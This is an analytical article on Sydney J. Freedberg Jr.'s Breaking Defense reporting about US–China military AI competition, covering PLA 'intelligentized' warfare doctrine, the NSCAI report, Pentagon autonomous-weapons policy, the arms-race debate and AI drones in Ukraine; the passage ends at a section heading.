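# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.'s reporting on US–China military AI competition

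## Freedberg's beat and the Chinese idea of "intelligentized" warfare

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is a defense journalist who covers artificial intelligence, robotics and cyber operations for Breaking Defense, a trade publication about the Pentagon and its suppliers. According to Breaking Defense, he began covering defense at *National Journal* magazine in 1997, started writing for the site in 2011 and was its deputy editor for the first decade, specializing in the US Army. He is now a contributing editor.

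One of Freedberg's first stories for Breaking Defense covered the "pivot to Asia", the Obama administration's shift from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan toward preparing for a possible air and sea war with China. AI has since become a large part of the US–China rivalry. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect AI to change how wars are fought. US officials cite that expectation when they argue for American military AI. So did the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which issued its final report in March 2021. Freedberg reports what such people say about Chinese plans and what outside specialists think of those statements.

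### How he builds a story

Most of his stories start from someone else's recent public statement or document. One covered a speech by Defense Secretary Mark Esper. An AI program had just beaten humans 5–0 in simulated dogfights, and Esper announced that a successor would be flying in real aircraft by 2024. Several pieces for Breaking Defense in early 2023 started from a Google report on Russian hacking, a revised Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and an admiral's complaint about losing access to the cloud at sea.

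Freedberg's stories begin with the news, then turn to outside experts, and then give his own explanation, often with some military history. *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024), his Breaking Defense story on whether the United States or China will make better use of AI, has all of these parts. The story draws on a January briefing, where Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told reporters that Western forces run too much through central headquarters. Freedberg sets that view beside those of Alexander Kott, a retired Army chief scientist, and three American specialists on the PLA. Freedberg himself explains why cloud computing favors big central servers, compares China's lively military debates with those of the Soviet Union and interwar Germany, and notes that winning commanders since the Bronze Age have used new technology to fight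 in new ways. The subheading gives the democratic West a possible edge. That judgment comes from Freedberg or his editors, and none of the experts he quotes puts it so broadly.

Such reporting is good evidence of what a named person claimed at a given time and of whether specialists at different institutions agree, but much weaker evidence of what Chinese generals have decided. Three of the experts in the Breaking Defense story rely on the PLA's published writings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. One of them, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the research organization RAND, told Freedberg that some Chinese authors want AI to give front-line commanders more freedom, but that an outsider can hardly tell whether the leadership is listening.

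Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, makes a similar point about Chinese military writings. The PLA "is not a hive mind", he wrote in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and foreign readers have to work out whether a text conveys orders from the top or one side of an argument. An essay in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, has the military establishment's tacit approval but falls well short of guidance. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) found that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of "intelligentization", its favorite new word, let alone a formal plan.

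### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Chinese military writers describe modernization as a progression through three kinds of war. Mechanized war relies on engines and armor. Informatized war (called "informationized" in many English texts) depends on networks, sensors and precision weapons. In intelligentized war, the next stage, AI does much of the perceiving, planning and controlling of machines. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, defines intelligentization even more loosely, as the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defense.

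The stages overlap. In late 2020 the Heritage Foundation's *Chinese Party Sets Bold Military Goal* reported that some PLA units flew drones and shared targets over data links while others were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns. That autumn, according to Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, the party added intelligentization to its formula for the armed forces and declared mechanization "basically accomplished". The party has since instructed the PLA to pursue all three stages together.

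Part of the appeal of intelligentized warfare is that it might cancel the United States' existing military lead. PLA authors like the phrase "overtaking on the curve", which refers to a driver passing a faster car by taking a bend more tightly. According to CSET, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission (the party body that commands the PLA), called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to do this. The Chinese analysts Dahm read in 2020 felt urgency because they all thought China was well behind the United States in military AI.

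PLA theorists expect a less sharp break from informatized warfare than the English translations suggest. The official English version of China's 2019 defense white paper describes war as evolving toward informatized warfare, with intelligent warfare on the horizon. Dahm found that the Chinese text instead describes informatized warfare as itself evolving, with the first signs of intelligentized warfare appearing within it. The 2002 white paper had announced informatized war in much the same style, and PLA theorists then argued for years before there was a doctrine. On Dahm's reading, the theorists were at the start of another such argument, and AI was a better tool for a strategy the PLA already had.

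That strategy is systems destruction warfare. The PLA regards an enemy force as a system of systems, made up of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supply, all linked by information. Destroying the parts one by one is slow and expensive, and breaking the links between them is quicker. According to Dahm, the PLA first tries to crash the enemy's information networks by missile, jamming or hacking, and then uses long-range precision weapons on the separated pieces. If the first step works well enough, the second may hardly be necessary.

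This idea is far better established in PLA writing than intelligentization. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 RAND study, *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, traced systems thinking through more than two decades of PLA writing: hundreds of articles, dozens of officers' textbooks, formal doctrine and the government's white papers. Readers of Freedberg's stories can therefore trust an expert's statement that the PLA means to attack networks more than a statement about how it means to use AI to do so.

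Multi-Domain Precision Warfare combines the two. PLA writers began discussing it in 2021 as a "core operational concept", a layer between China's secret top-level strategy and its rules for joint operations. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the PLA would use big data and AI to find weak points in the US military system and direct forces from every domain (land, sea, air, space, cyber) against them under a central command. The concept may be largely a new name for the older idea with AI added. Wuthnow's *PLA Systems Attack*, a 2026 briefing for the US National Defense University, joins the two terms with a slash.

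A hypothetical attack on an American air operations center at a base in the western Pacific illustrates the mechanism. The center plans and directs the theater's air campaign. In this example, it communicates with its fighters, tankers and ships through a satellite link, a cable and a relay aircraft.

1. Chinese satellites, radars and ships collect images and radio emissions from the area, and hackers already inside US networks add records of message traffic. Software combines all this into a map of which unit talks to which, how often and by what route.
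2. The software estimates what would stop working if each link failed. It might find that the tanker schedule matters most, because the fighters cannot reach the battle without refueling, and that the schedule travels by satellite with the cable as backup.
3. The software drafts several plans and a commander picks one. Jammers blanket the satellite link, a missile hits the station where the cable comes ashore, and hackers alter some of the messages that go through the relay aircraft.
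4. The Americans switch to other frequencies and relays. The software detects the new pattern and proposes the next targets, ideally faster than the Americans can adapt.
5. Tankers, fighters and ships no longer act together, and long-range missiles attack them separately.

The Pentagon's analysts list many of the physical capabilities involved. China had more than 359 intelligence and surveillance satellites in January 2024, more than three times as many as in 2018, and its strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland. The analysts also expect Chinese hackers to target US command networks and logistics early in a war. The commander's role in the third step is based on Kevin Pollpeter of the research organization CNA, who told Freedberg that PLA writers picture AI as a kind of chief of staff that generates options for a human to choose from. The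 example of altered messages comes from Dean Cheng, then at the US Institute of Peace, who asked in the same Breaking Defense story how far anyone would trust a radio net on which every third message had been changed.

Jammers and missiles are old technology, but AI would add the map and speed up the fourth step. In Dahm's account, Chinese authors like to explain this with the OODA loop, the American strategist John Boyd's model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They think deciding is the slow part and want machines to shorten it. Dahm adds that military networks are becoming so complicated that only AI could analyze and attack them in real time.

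The plan's obvious weakness is that the attacker needs a network too. Satellites must pass data to headquarters, which must pass orders to launchers, and an enemy can jam, hack or deceive any of them. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, find that many PLA decision-makers have begun to recognize that building AI into their forces might create such vulnerabilities. The defender can also automate. Kott described to Freedberg an AI that would detect a dead relay and route traffic around it.

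### What the Pentagon told Congress

Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year on China's military, and successive reports show how terms such as "intelligentized" warfare entered official American thinking. The judgments in these reports are the Pentagon's, not Freedberg's.

The department mentioned intelligentized warfare once in its 2019 report and made it a theme of the September 1, 2020 edition. C4ISRNET's *China moves toward new ‘intelligentized’ approach to warfare, says Pentagon* summarized the new assessment that Chinese leaders expected AI, cloud computing, big data and unmanned systems to bring a revolution in military affairs by speeding up information processing and decisions. The department had doubts from the beginning, noting that the PLA would need a lot of good data on foreign militaries and skilled people who might be hard to recruit and keep, and that handing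 decisions to junior commanders could clash with the PLA's centralized habits.

In the following year's edition, the Department of Defense (2021) reported that the party had set a new milestone for 2027, which the department understood as networking the PLA's capabilities into a system of systems for intelligentized warfare. Success could give Beijing "more credible military options" against Taiwan. The department said little about how the PLA would use the technology, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's 2021 China Military Power Report* (2021) pointed out the day after publication.

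Analysts disagree about what the date means. August 1, 2027, is the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding, and the Jamestown Foundation's *China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* argues that the goal marks the anniversary and did not speed up the existing timetable. The official goal is to accelerate the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, which is too vague for outsiders to measure.

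Systems destruction warfare and Multi-Domain Precision Warfare became prominent in the Pentagon's China Military Power Report in 2022. In *China Military Power Report Examines Changes in Beijing's Strategy*, Garamone (2022) reported that an unnamed senior defense official, speaking to reporters, described the first as the PLA's next way of war and the second as a method for finding weaknesses across an adversary's whole system and exploiting them until it collapses. The October 2023 edition, excerpted by Erickson (2023), noted that Xi Jinping had reaffirmed the 2027 milestone at the party congress a year earlier. After the next edition came out in December 2024, SpaceNews observed that the precision warfare concept resembled ideas the Pentagon had pioneered.

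The December 2025 edition is blunter about Taiwan. In its executive summary, the Department of Defense wrote that Beijing expects to have a military that can "fight and win a war on Taiwan" by the end of 2027. In the chapter behind that sentence, the analysts are more careful, writing that China "obfuscates" its goals and has not disclosed significant requirements of its 2027 goal. The PLA ties that goal to a capability it calls "strategic decisive victory". They judge that this "likely" means being able to prevail at acceptable cost and "probably" refers to a fight over Taiwan with the United States involved. The summary omits both hedges, and Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’* (2025) quoted the summary's sentence.

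In the same edition, the analysts wrote that China believes the next revolution in military affairs will come when armed forces fully integrate AI. Five years after the department made this kind of warfare a theme of its reporting, they said the PLA "is still developing" the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare and had spent 2024 experimenting. They listed Chinese investment in unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision aids, cyber operations and information campaigns. The Breaking Defense article included none of this and instead covered warheads, missile silos, satellites, hacking and joint patrols with Russia.

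## The case that the United States must move first, and the programs it supported

Chinese military authors want machines to shorten the slow, human part of the OODA loop, and American officials use the same model to argue that US forces must do so first. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), made that argument in November 2020 at an online forum of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon had created the JAIC in 2018 to help the rest of the department adopt AI.

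According to Breaking Defense's *JAIC Chief Asks*, Groen began with 1914, when great powers went to war with technology they barely understood and cavalrymen with lances charged machine guns. He fears that commanders who plan by radio call and PowerPoint slide will fare about as badly against an enemy equipped with AI. As a Marine intelligence officer, he had briefed commanders from charts that were a day out of date, and small units had gone into dangerous places without current intelligence. When they came under fire, they often had to wait on the radio while a headquarters worked out how to support them. US forces could usually survive such delays against the Taliban or the Iraqi army, but Groen does not think they could against a modern, well-armed enemy.

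The reporter quotes only Groen, though skeptics were easy to find. The Diplomat (2020) said that same month that the "hard sell" of military AI often gives observers pause. Freedberg's authorship of the story is unconfirmed, although Breaking Defense lists another Groen story under his name.

### Why a small lead in speed grows

Freedberg, not Groen, explains the OODA loop in the story. Boyd devised the loop to explain jet dogfights in the Korean War, but a headquarters also observes, orients, decides and acts. For example, an American staff might observe on drone video that an enemy tank column is crossing a bridge. It orients itself by comparing the video with other reports, and concludes that the tanks are heading for a supply depot. The commander decides to shell the depot road, and the guns act on the order an hour after the drone passed over. If the enemy needs only 50 minutes for its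 own loop, the column got new orders ten minutes before the guns fired and may have left the road. The Americans would then have to begin their second loop by looking for the tanks again.

The table extends this example. The enemy issues an order every 50 minutes throughout. In the middle columns every American loop takes 60 minutes, and in the last two each loop takes 10 percent longer than the one before.

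| American order | Minute issued (steady pace) | Enemy orders by then | Minute issued (slowing pace) | Enemy orders by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 2nd | 120 | 2 | 126 | 2 |
| 5th | 300 | 6 | 366 | 7 |
| 10th | 600 | 12 | 956 | 19 |

If both sides keep a steady pace, the enemy's lead grows at a constant rate, to twelve orders against ten. Freedberg writes that the lead compounds, but that happens only if falling behind makes the next loop slower or worse. This is plausible, because a staff that is behind must first find out what changed while it was deciding. Freedberg imagines a commander so late that he orders units the enemy has already destroyed to reinforce positions the enemy has already taken. But the 10 percent in the table is invented, and the size of the effect depends almost entirely on that number.

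The table also assumes that the faster side gets things right. If software mistakes a refugee convoy for the tank column, faster decisions mean that the guns fire on the refugees sooner. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) attributes the recent excitement about AI to progress in drawing predictions from data, which mostly helps with observing and orienting. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in favorable institutional conditions that may not exist in war. Groen allowed for some of this when he told the forum that AI is "not a panacea" and that friction will always be with us.

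The argument's historical evidence comes from 1940 rather than 1914. The French had more tanks than the Germans, and mostly better-armed ones, but the Germans put radios in every vehicle they could and made decisions faster. The Germans also had a more flexible doctrine, so radios were only part of their advantage. Groen made the related point that adding AI to existing routines "will only get you so far."

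In a January interview with Breaking Defense (2021), Groen gave a reason besides speed for adopting AI. A modern command post is "a rocket magnet" because enemy drones and satellites can easily find its many staff officers, diesel generators and fields of antennas. If AI did the monitoring and compiling, the headquarters could shrink and would no longer be such an easy target.

Both sides had machine guns in 1914, and the result was four years of stalemate rather than a quick victory for whichever army bought them first. The comparison is a good argument for adopting AI if every other army has it, but a much weaker argument for adopting it first.

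Groen also leaves out how that war began. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilize, so when Russia mobilized at the end of July, German generals pressed for war at once. Governments feared moving second. On this reading, the armies of 1914 already moved too fast for the diplomats, and quicker staff work would have made things worse. Some American officers have had the same worry about AI. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley 2018), an article on AI in strategic decisions, opens with an imagined morning in 2024 when US and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange. Even if Groen is right about how to fight a war, his remedy could make one more likely.

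### The commission's version

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) brought Congress the argument from speed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. *Breaking Defense* covered the commission well before it finished. The site's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons* (2019) quotes the commissioners' interim report of November 2019, in which they said they were "not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" but called for examining AI "through a military lens" because of what America's competitors were doing. In October 2020 the site reported Work's warning, on a call with reporters, that China was trying to become "a technological hegemon". Schmidt said on the same call that the commission had timed its latest recommendations to influence that year's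 defense bill. Freedberg's authorship of these two stories is also unconfirmed.

The NSCAI commissioners approved their *Final Report* on March 1, 2021. Inside Defense noted that they framed most of their findings in terms of competition with China. In the executive summary, they wrote that people without AI will not be able to keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, and that trying to would be "an invitation to disaster". This is Groen's argument, and it calls for keeping pace. They based the further claim that the United States must lead on "significant first-mover advantages", which the summary lists among the things "we know".

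In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and wrote that "we must win" the competition with it. They were writing about AI in general, while the Chinese analysts in Dahm's study thought their country was well behind in military AI.

The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's chapter *AI and Warfare* defines this as troops having basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition doesn't specify what the forces should be able to do with AI, so the Pentagon could meet it without making decisions any faster than before. By the end of 2021, the department was to set readiness goals and define the architecture of a joint warfighting network.

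Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that the commission wanted Pentagon spending on AI research to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, with another $32 billion a year for non-defense research by 2026. Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion more for chip factories. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House panels that the country should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and thanked Congress for already putting several earlier recommendations into law.

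The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners argued that governments had failed since 2014 to agree on a definition of such weapons. They also thought nobody could verify a ban, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside other countries' weapons. They expected promises from Russia or China to be empty, so a treaty would mostly restrain law-abiding countries. They thought a human should authorize an attack on a target or group of targets, and the weapon could then complete the remaining steps by itself.

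In the same chapter, the NSCAI commissioners warned that AI would probably speed up war and leave less time to calm a crisis. They also warned that the race might pressure governments to field untested systems and to prefer designs that react too quickly for effective human oversight. They asked Washington to discuss these risks with Moscow and Beijing, and saw growing signs that China was interested in formal talks. They also wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and wanted Russia and China to make similar pledges.

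The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify those nuclear pledges either. They thought the pledges could still be stabilizing, since a government that does not fear an automated launch system on the other side has less reason to build one. That argument is sensible, but it weakens their objection to a weapons ban, where they treat the lack of verification as a reason against any agreement. They may have treated the two differently because human control of nuclear launch was already American policy, while a ban would take away weapons they wanted. Their advice to the Pentagon contains a similar tension. They urge its leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk" in pursuing new technology, but they also ask for rigorous testing, which takes time, and they argue for hurrying because time is short.

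### What the China argument changed

The fact that an official cites China to defend a program does not show that China caused it. American military AI predates the current rivalry with China. According to the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), the US military developed AI software for planning the movement of people and supplies in the late 1980s. The Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed up its use of big data and machine learning in April 2017, three months before China unveiled its national AI plan.

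The dogfight tests are a good example of a program that came to be justified by competition with China. Freedberg's *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024* (Breaking Defense, 2020) presents Defense Secretary Esper's announcement of the tests as a challenge to China and Russia. But Esper's examples of Chinese AI were armed drones for export and the surveillance of Uighurs and Hong Kong protesters, none of which involved air combat. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the program, would not call the flights a competition between humans and AI. Its spokesperson told Freedberg that the aim was human-machine teaming, with sensors on the pilots to measure how far they trusted the software.

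DARPA had planned the first live one-on-one dogfights for early 2023, and they took place that September. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced that AI had flown an F-16 against a human-piloted one. Fortune (2024) reported no indication that China had found a way to run such tests outside a simulator, which suggests that the United States was not behind in this area of military AI.

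Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to share data quickly among all its forces, has several justifications. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Project Convergence* (2020) describes a plan to connect every service's sensors in a single network that might, in theory, work better and cost less. Axios' *The military is calling in AI for support* (2020) reported that troops in firefights still passed most information by radio, from one person to the next. Both reasons would apply even if China had no AI. Groen also cited the modern enemy and the race for tempo, and told Breaking Defense that only AI could manage so much data.

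Breaking Defense also lists two 2023 stories on autonomous weapons under Freedberg's name, about decisions in which China played a smaller part. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, has required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a human in the loop for every lethal decision, although many people, including generals, believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that no Pentagon policy contains that rule.

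The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, explained that Pentagon rules require the department to reissue, update or cancel a directive every ten years. He also told Breaking Defense that the revision took account of a "dramatic, expanded vision" of AI's role in future operations. Lawfare reports that some leaders inside the department had taken the old review process for a barrier to developing autonomous weapons at all.

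In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), Freedberg reported that outside experts think the new version of the policy makes robotic weapons easier to build. It adds a flowchart and a working group to guide programs through senior review, and it widens the exemptions. A robot may now defend itself against equipment, though not people, without that review, and Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University pointed out that almost any shot fired in enemy territory could count as defense. Automatic defenses against missile salvos keep their exemption even when the human supervisor is somewhere else on the network. Freedberg explained that if the network fails, the weapon may still fire, which could save lives in a real attack or kill people in a false alarm. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for "urgent military need".

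Freedberg himself brought China into the story, writing that the changes were great news for anyone worried mainly about falling behind Russia and China, and less so for anyone worried about arms control. That fairly describes who gains from the revision, but it does not explain why the Pentagon made it. Horowitz's explanation does not depend on competition with a foreign rival.

Freedberg's summary also differs from the official reasons in the treaty story. In February 2023, 33 countries meeting in Costa Rica called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023), Freedberg wrote that the United States in essence feared a treaty would hobble the countries that complied with it. The State Department (2023) did not make that argument in its written answers, which the site published with the story. Officials wrote that governments still disagreed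 about which weapons were at issue and what the problem was, so negotiations would probably fail, and that diplomats should first clarify how existing law applies. They mentioned Russia and China once, to contrast those countries' opaque policies with American openness. The fear that a treaty would bind only law-abiding countries is much closer to the case the commission made two years earlier.

This time Freedberg quoted critics, including Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who told him that the voluntary American principles were commendable but unenforceable, so any state could endorse them and then violate them with impunity. China's position was hardly more helpful to a ban, since its proposed definition covered only indiscriminate weapons that operate without human oversight and cannot be switched off. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that 152 countries voted that December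 for a UN resolution on the dangers of autonomous weapons, with four against and 11 abstaining.

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023 as a plan to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people by fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She argued for mass as much as speed. The same month, according to Public Citizen, Hicks said the Pentagon had laid the foundations for an "AI-empowered military", including the joint network that began as JADC2.

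In the AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth returned to an emphasis on speed, telling the department to become an "AI-first" force and to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. By March the Pentagon was openly feuding with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the department believes it needs the most capable models without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. In 2021 the commission had listed pressure to field untested systems among the dangers of the race.

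## The case against calling it an arms race

Hegseth wants speed because he thinks military AI will be a race, "and therefore speed wins". Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), quote and attack that remark in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They and some other skeptics think the word "race" misdescribes what the United States and China are doing. Others think the word mainly serves the people who sell AI. Many also fear that treating the competition as a race makes accidents and escalation more likely.

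### A contest in adoption

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, and he is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He agrees that the US and Chinese militaries are competing, but in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that military spending on it was far too low to count as an arms race.

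Scharre took his test from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research in a 2020 Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion, or roughly 0.7 percent. Doubling that research in a single year would add less than one percentage point to the budget's growth.

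In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said AI made up roughly 1 percent of the defense budget and called the contest an "adoption competition". He said that getting a technology first matters less than working out how to use it, as armies had to do with the tank and the airplane.

The 1 percent figure depends heavily on what one counts. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that the whole world spent $4.6 billion on military AI in 2022 and twice that in 2023, yet Bloomberg's figure for American research alone was already higher in 2020. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request makes counting harder. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), it includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed Replicator and received $225.9 million the year before. The Department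 of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) uses an even broader category, and Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) uses a much narrower one.

| What one counts | Amount | Share of the Pentagon's budget or request |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| "Collaborative autonomy", 2027 request | $4.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 3.8% |
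| "Next generation technology and autonomy", 2027 request | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

Much of the drone money would buy things other than AI, including $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack. Most of the money may never arrive, because the Pentagon put all but $1 billion of the group's request into a separate reconciliation bill. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported in August that none of the congressional spending bills had accounted for that bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the group. In October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion. If Congress agrees, Scharre will be able to defend his 1 percent figure only by counting the software but not the drones it runs on.

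Even if Scharre is right about the money, a country can lose a war by adopting AI too slowly. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) also calls the rivalry an adoption contest, but does not treat that as reassuring. Beijing steers universities, laboratories and commercial suppliers toward military needs and tries to remove the contracting barriers between them. Scharre himself thinks early adopters gain a great deal. Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person, while Russia, which industrialized slowly, increased its output per person by only 7 percent.

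Still, dropping the term "arms race" affects what a government should do. If adoption decides the contest, training, testing and purchasing rules deserve the attention that now goes to being first.

Arbel and Tokson add that this race has no finish line and that leads in AI don't last. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind. The professors admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, and that new military technology can give a temporary advantage on the battlefield. That is a large concession, since a war might come while one side has the advantage. But it was a laboratory that caught up in four months, and armed forces are much slower. The AI that beat humans in simulated dogfights in 2020 did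 not lead to a live test against a piloted F-16 until three years later, which fits Scharre's view that adoption is the slow part.

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said on The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the United States and China have such different goals for AI that it is hard to call the contest a race.

### Who gains from the word

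Heidy Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. In remarks that the institute reproduces, she said that the arms race with China now serves to justify industrial policy that benefits technology companies and to "avert safety and security scrutiny within military applications". She added that the companies win favor with the government by promising unsubstantiated technologies.

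*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the longer argument, starting with the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, asked how safe nuclear power had to be before the public should accept it. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risk people accept in ordinary life. Starr thought engineers should measure a risk and a democratic society should decide whether to take it. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies now do both. They also accuse the companies of using terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" much more loosely than engineers in other dangerous fields do. This could weaken the United States against China, because an enemy can exploit insecure software.

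Their historical comparison is less helpful than it looks because Starr's limit was for power stations, while the arms race of his day was about bombs. Their evidence on motives is better, and Arbel and Tokson add to it. For example, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, the head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China".

Critics say much the same about the commission. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* brings up Schmidt's past at Google and accuses big technology companies of exploiting fear to block safety checks. Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sell cloud computing to the government, were also members. The commission then recommended spending far more public money on AI.

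An interested party can be right, though. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that the military is short of money for AI software, and Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells it. He discloses this, and anyone can check his main evidence. In June 2026 the White House ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated funding for the software. The commission's belief in large first-mover advantages is much harder to check, and its members' business interests are a good reason to ask for the evidence.

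### Freedberg on the drones that fizzled

Some of the promises Khlaaf distrusts can be checked against the war in Ukraine, and Freedberg (2024) examined one of them in *The revolution that wasn't*. In the fall of 2023, Russia and Ukraine both boasted of small attack drones with software that could recognize a target and home in on it. An ordinary attack drone needs a pilot, who watches its video and steers it by radio. The enemy can jam the radio link, or trace the signal and shell the pilot. A drone that could finish the flight by itself would avoid both dangers, and one person could oversee a whole swarm.

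Freedberg wrote that neither side's AI drones seemed to have made a measurable difference after more than four months at the front. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS had just called the Russian claims unverified. Then the freelance journalist David Hambling noticed that recent videos from Russia's Lancet drones no longer showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". He concluded that the Russians had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Pettyjohn, Kott and Sam Bendett of CNA told Freedberg that he was probably right.

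Freedberg made clear that the evidence was thin. Hambling had about two weeks of videos without the box, and even the older videos could not show whether the software had steered the drone or only highlighted the target for the pilot. Nobody could determine that without Russian documents or the drone's code. Bendett had also spoken to Hambling for the original article, so his agreement is weaker support than it seems.

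Freedberg's experts did not think putting AI on small drones was hopeless, but their main doubt, according to Breaking Defense, was about cost. The upgraded Lancet carries less than seven pounds of explosive and has little room for a powerful computer, and volunteers assemble many Ukrainian drones on kitchen tables. Pettyjohn said both armies would rather buy lots of cheap drones and accept that jamming will stop some of them. Countries with bigger budgets could choose differently, which is why the story suggests that the United States or China might succeed, though Freedberg added that the task would be daunting even for them. Kott was more hopeful because the software need not be perfect. In many cases, he said, "20 percent is good enough".

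Skeptics also appear elsewhere in Freedberg's work, including the arms-control advocate Michael Klare and the experts who warned against using AI to micromanage a war from headquarters. Some American experts told him for a story on quantum technology that a couple of Beijing's top priorities may be dead ends, according to the story's summary in Breaking Defense, which also says the two countries "are racing". The skeptics in these stories doubt particular machines and policies, and Freedberg does not dispute the rivalry itself.

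His judgment on the drones held up for at least a year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found the two armies still competing to develop such drones. That October Scharre told Rodriguez that most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front were still remotely controlled and did not work together. There has been progress on a smaller scale. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies developing standalone AI software that can run on many different drones, which may ease the cost problem. The Air Current reports success in some narrow uses.

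By May 2026, Arbel and Tokson were writing that both countries deploy drones that can find and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission. They mention this in passing and give no numbers. Their claim is compatible with Scharre's account if only a few drones can do this. "Fizzled" is now too strong a word for the technology, but the swarm controlled by one person has yet to appear.

### Accidents, escalation and talking to Beijing

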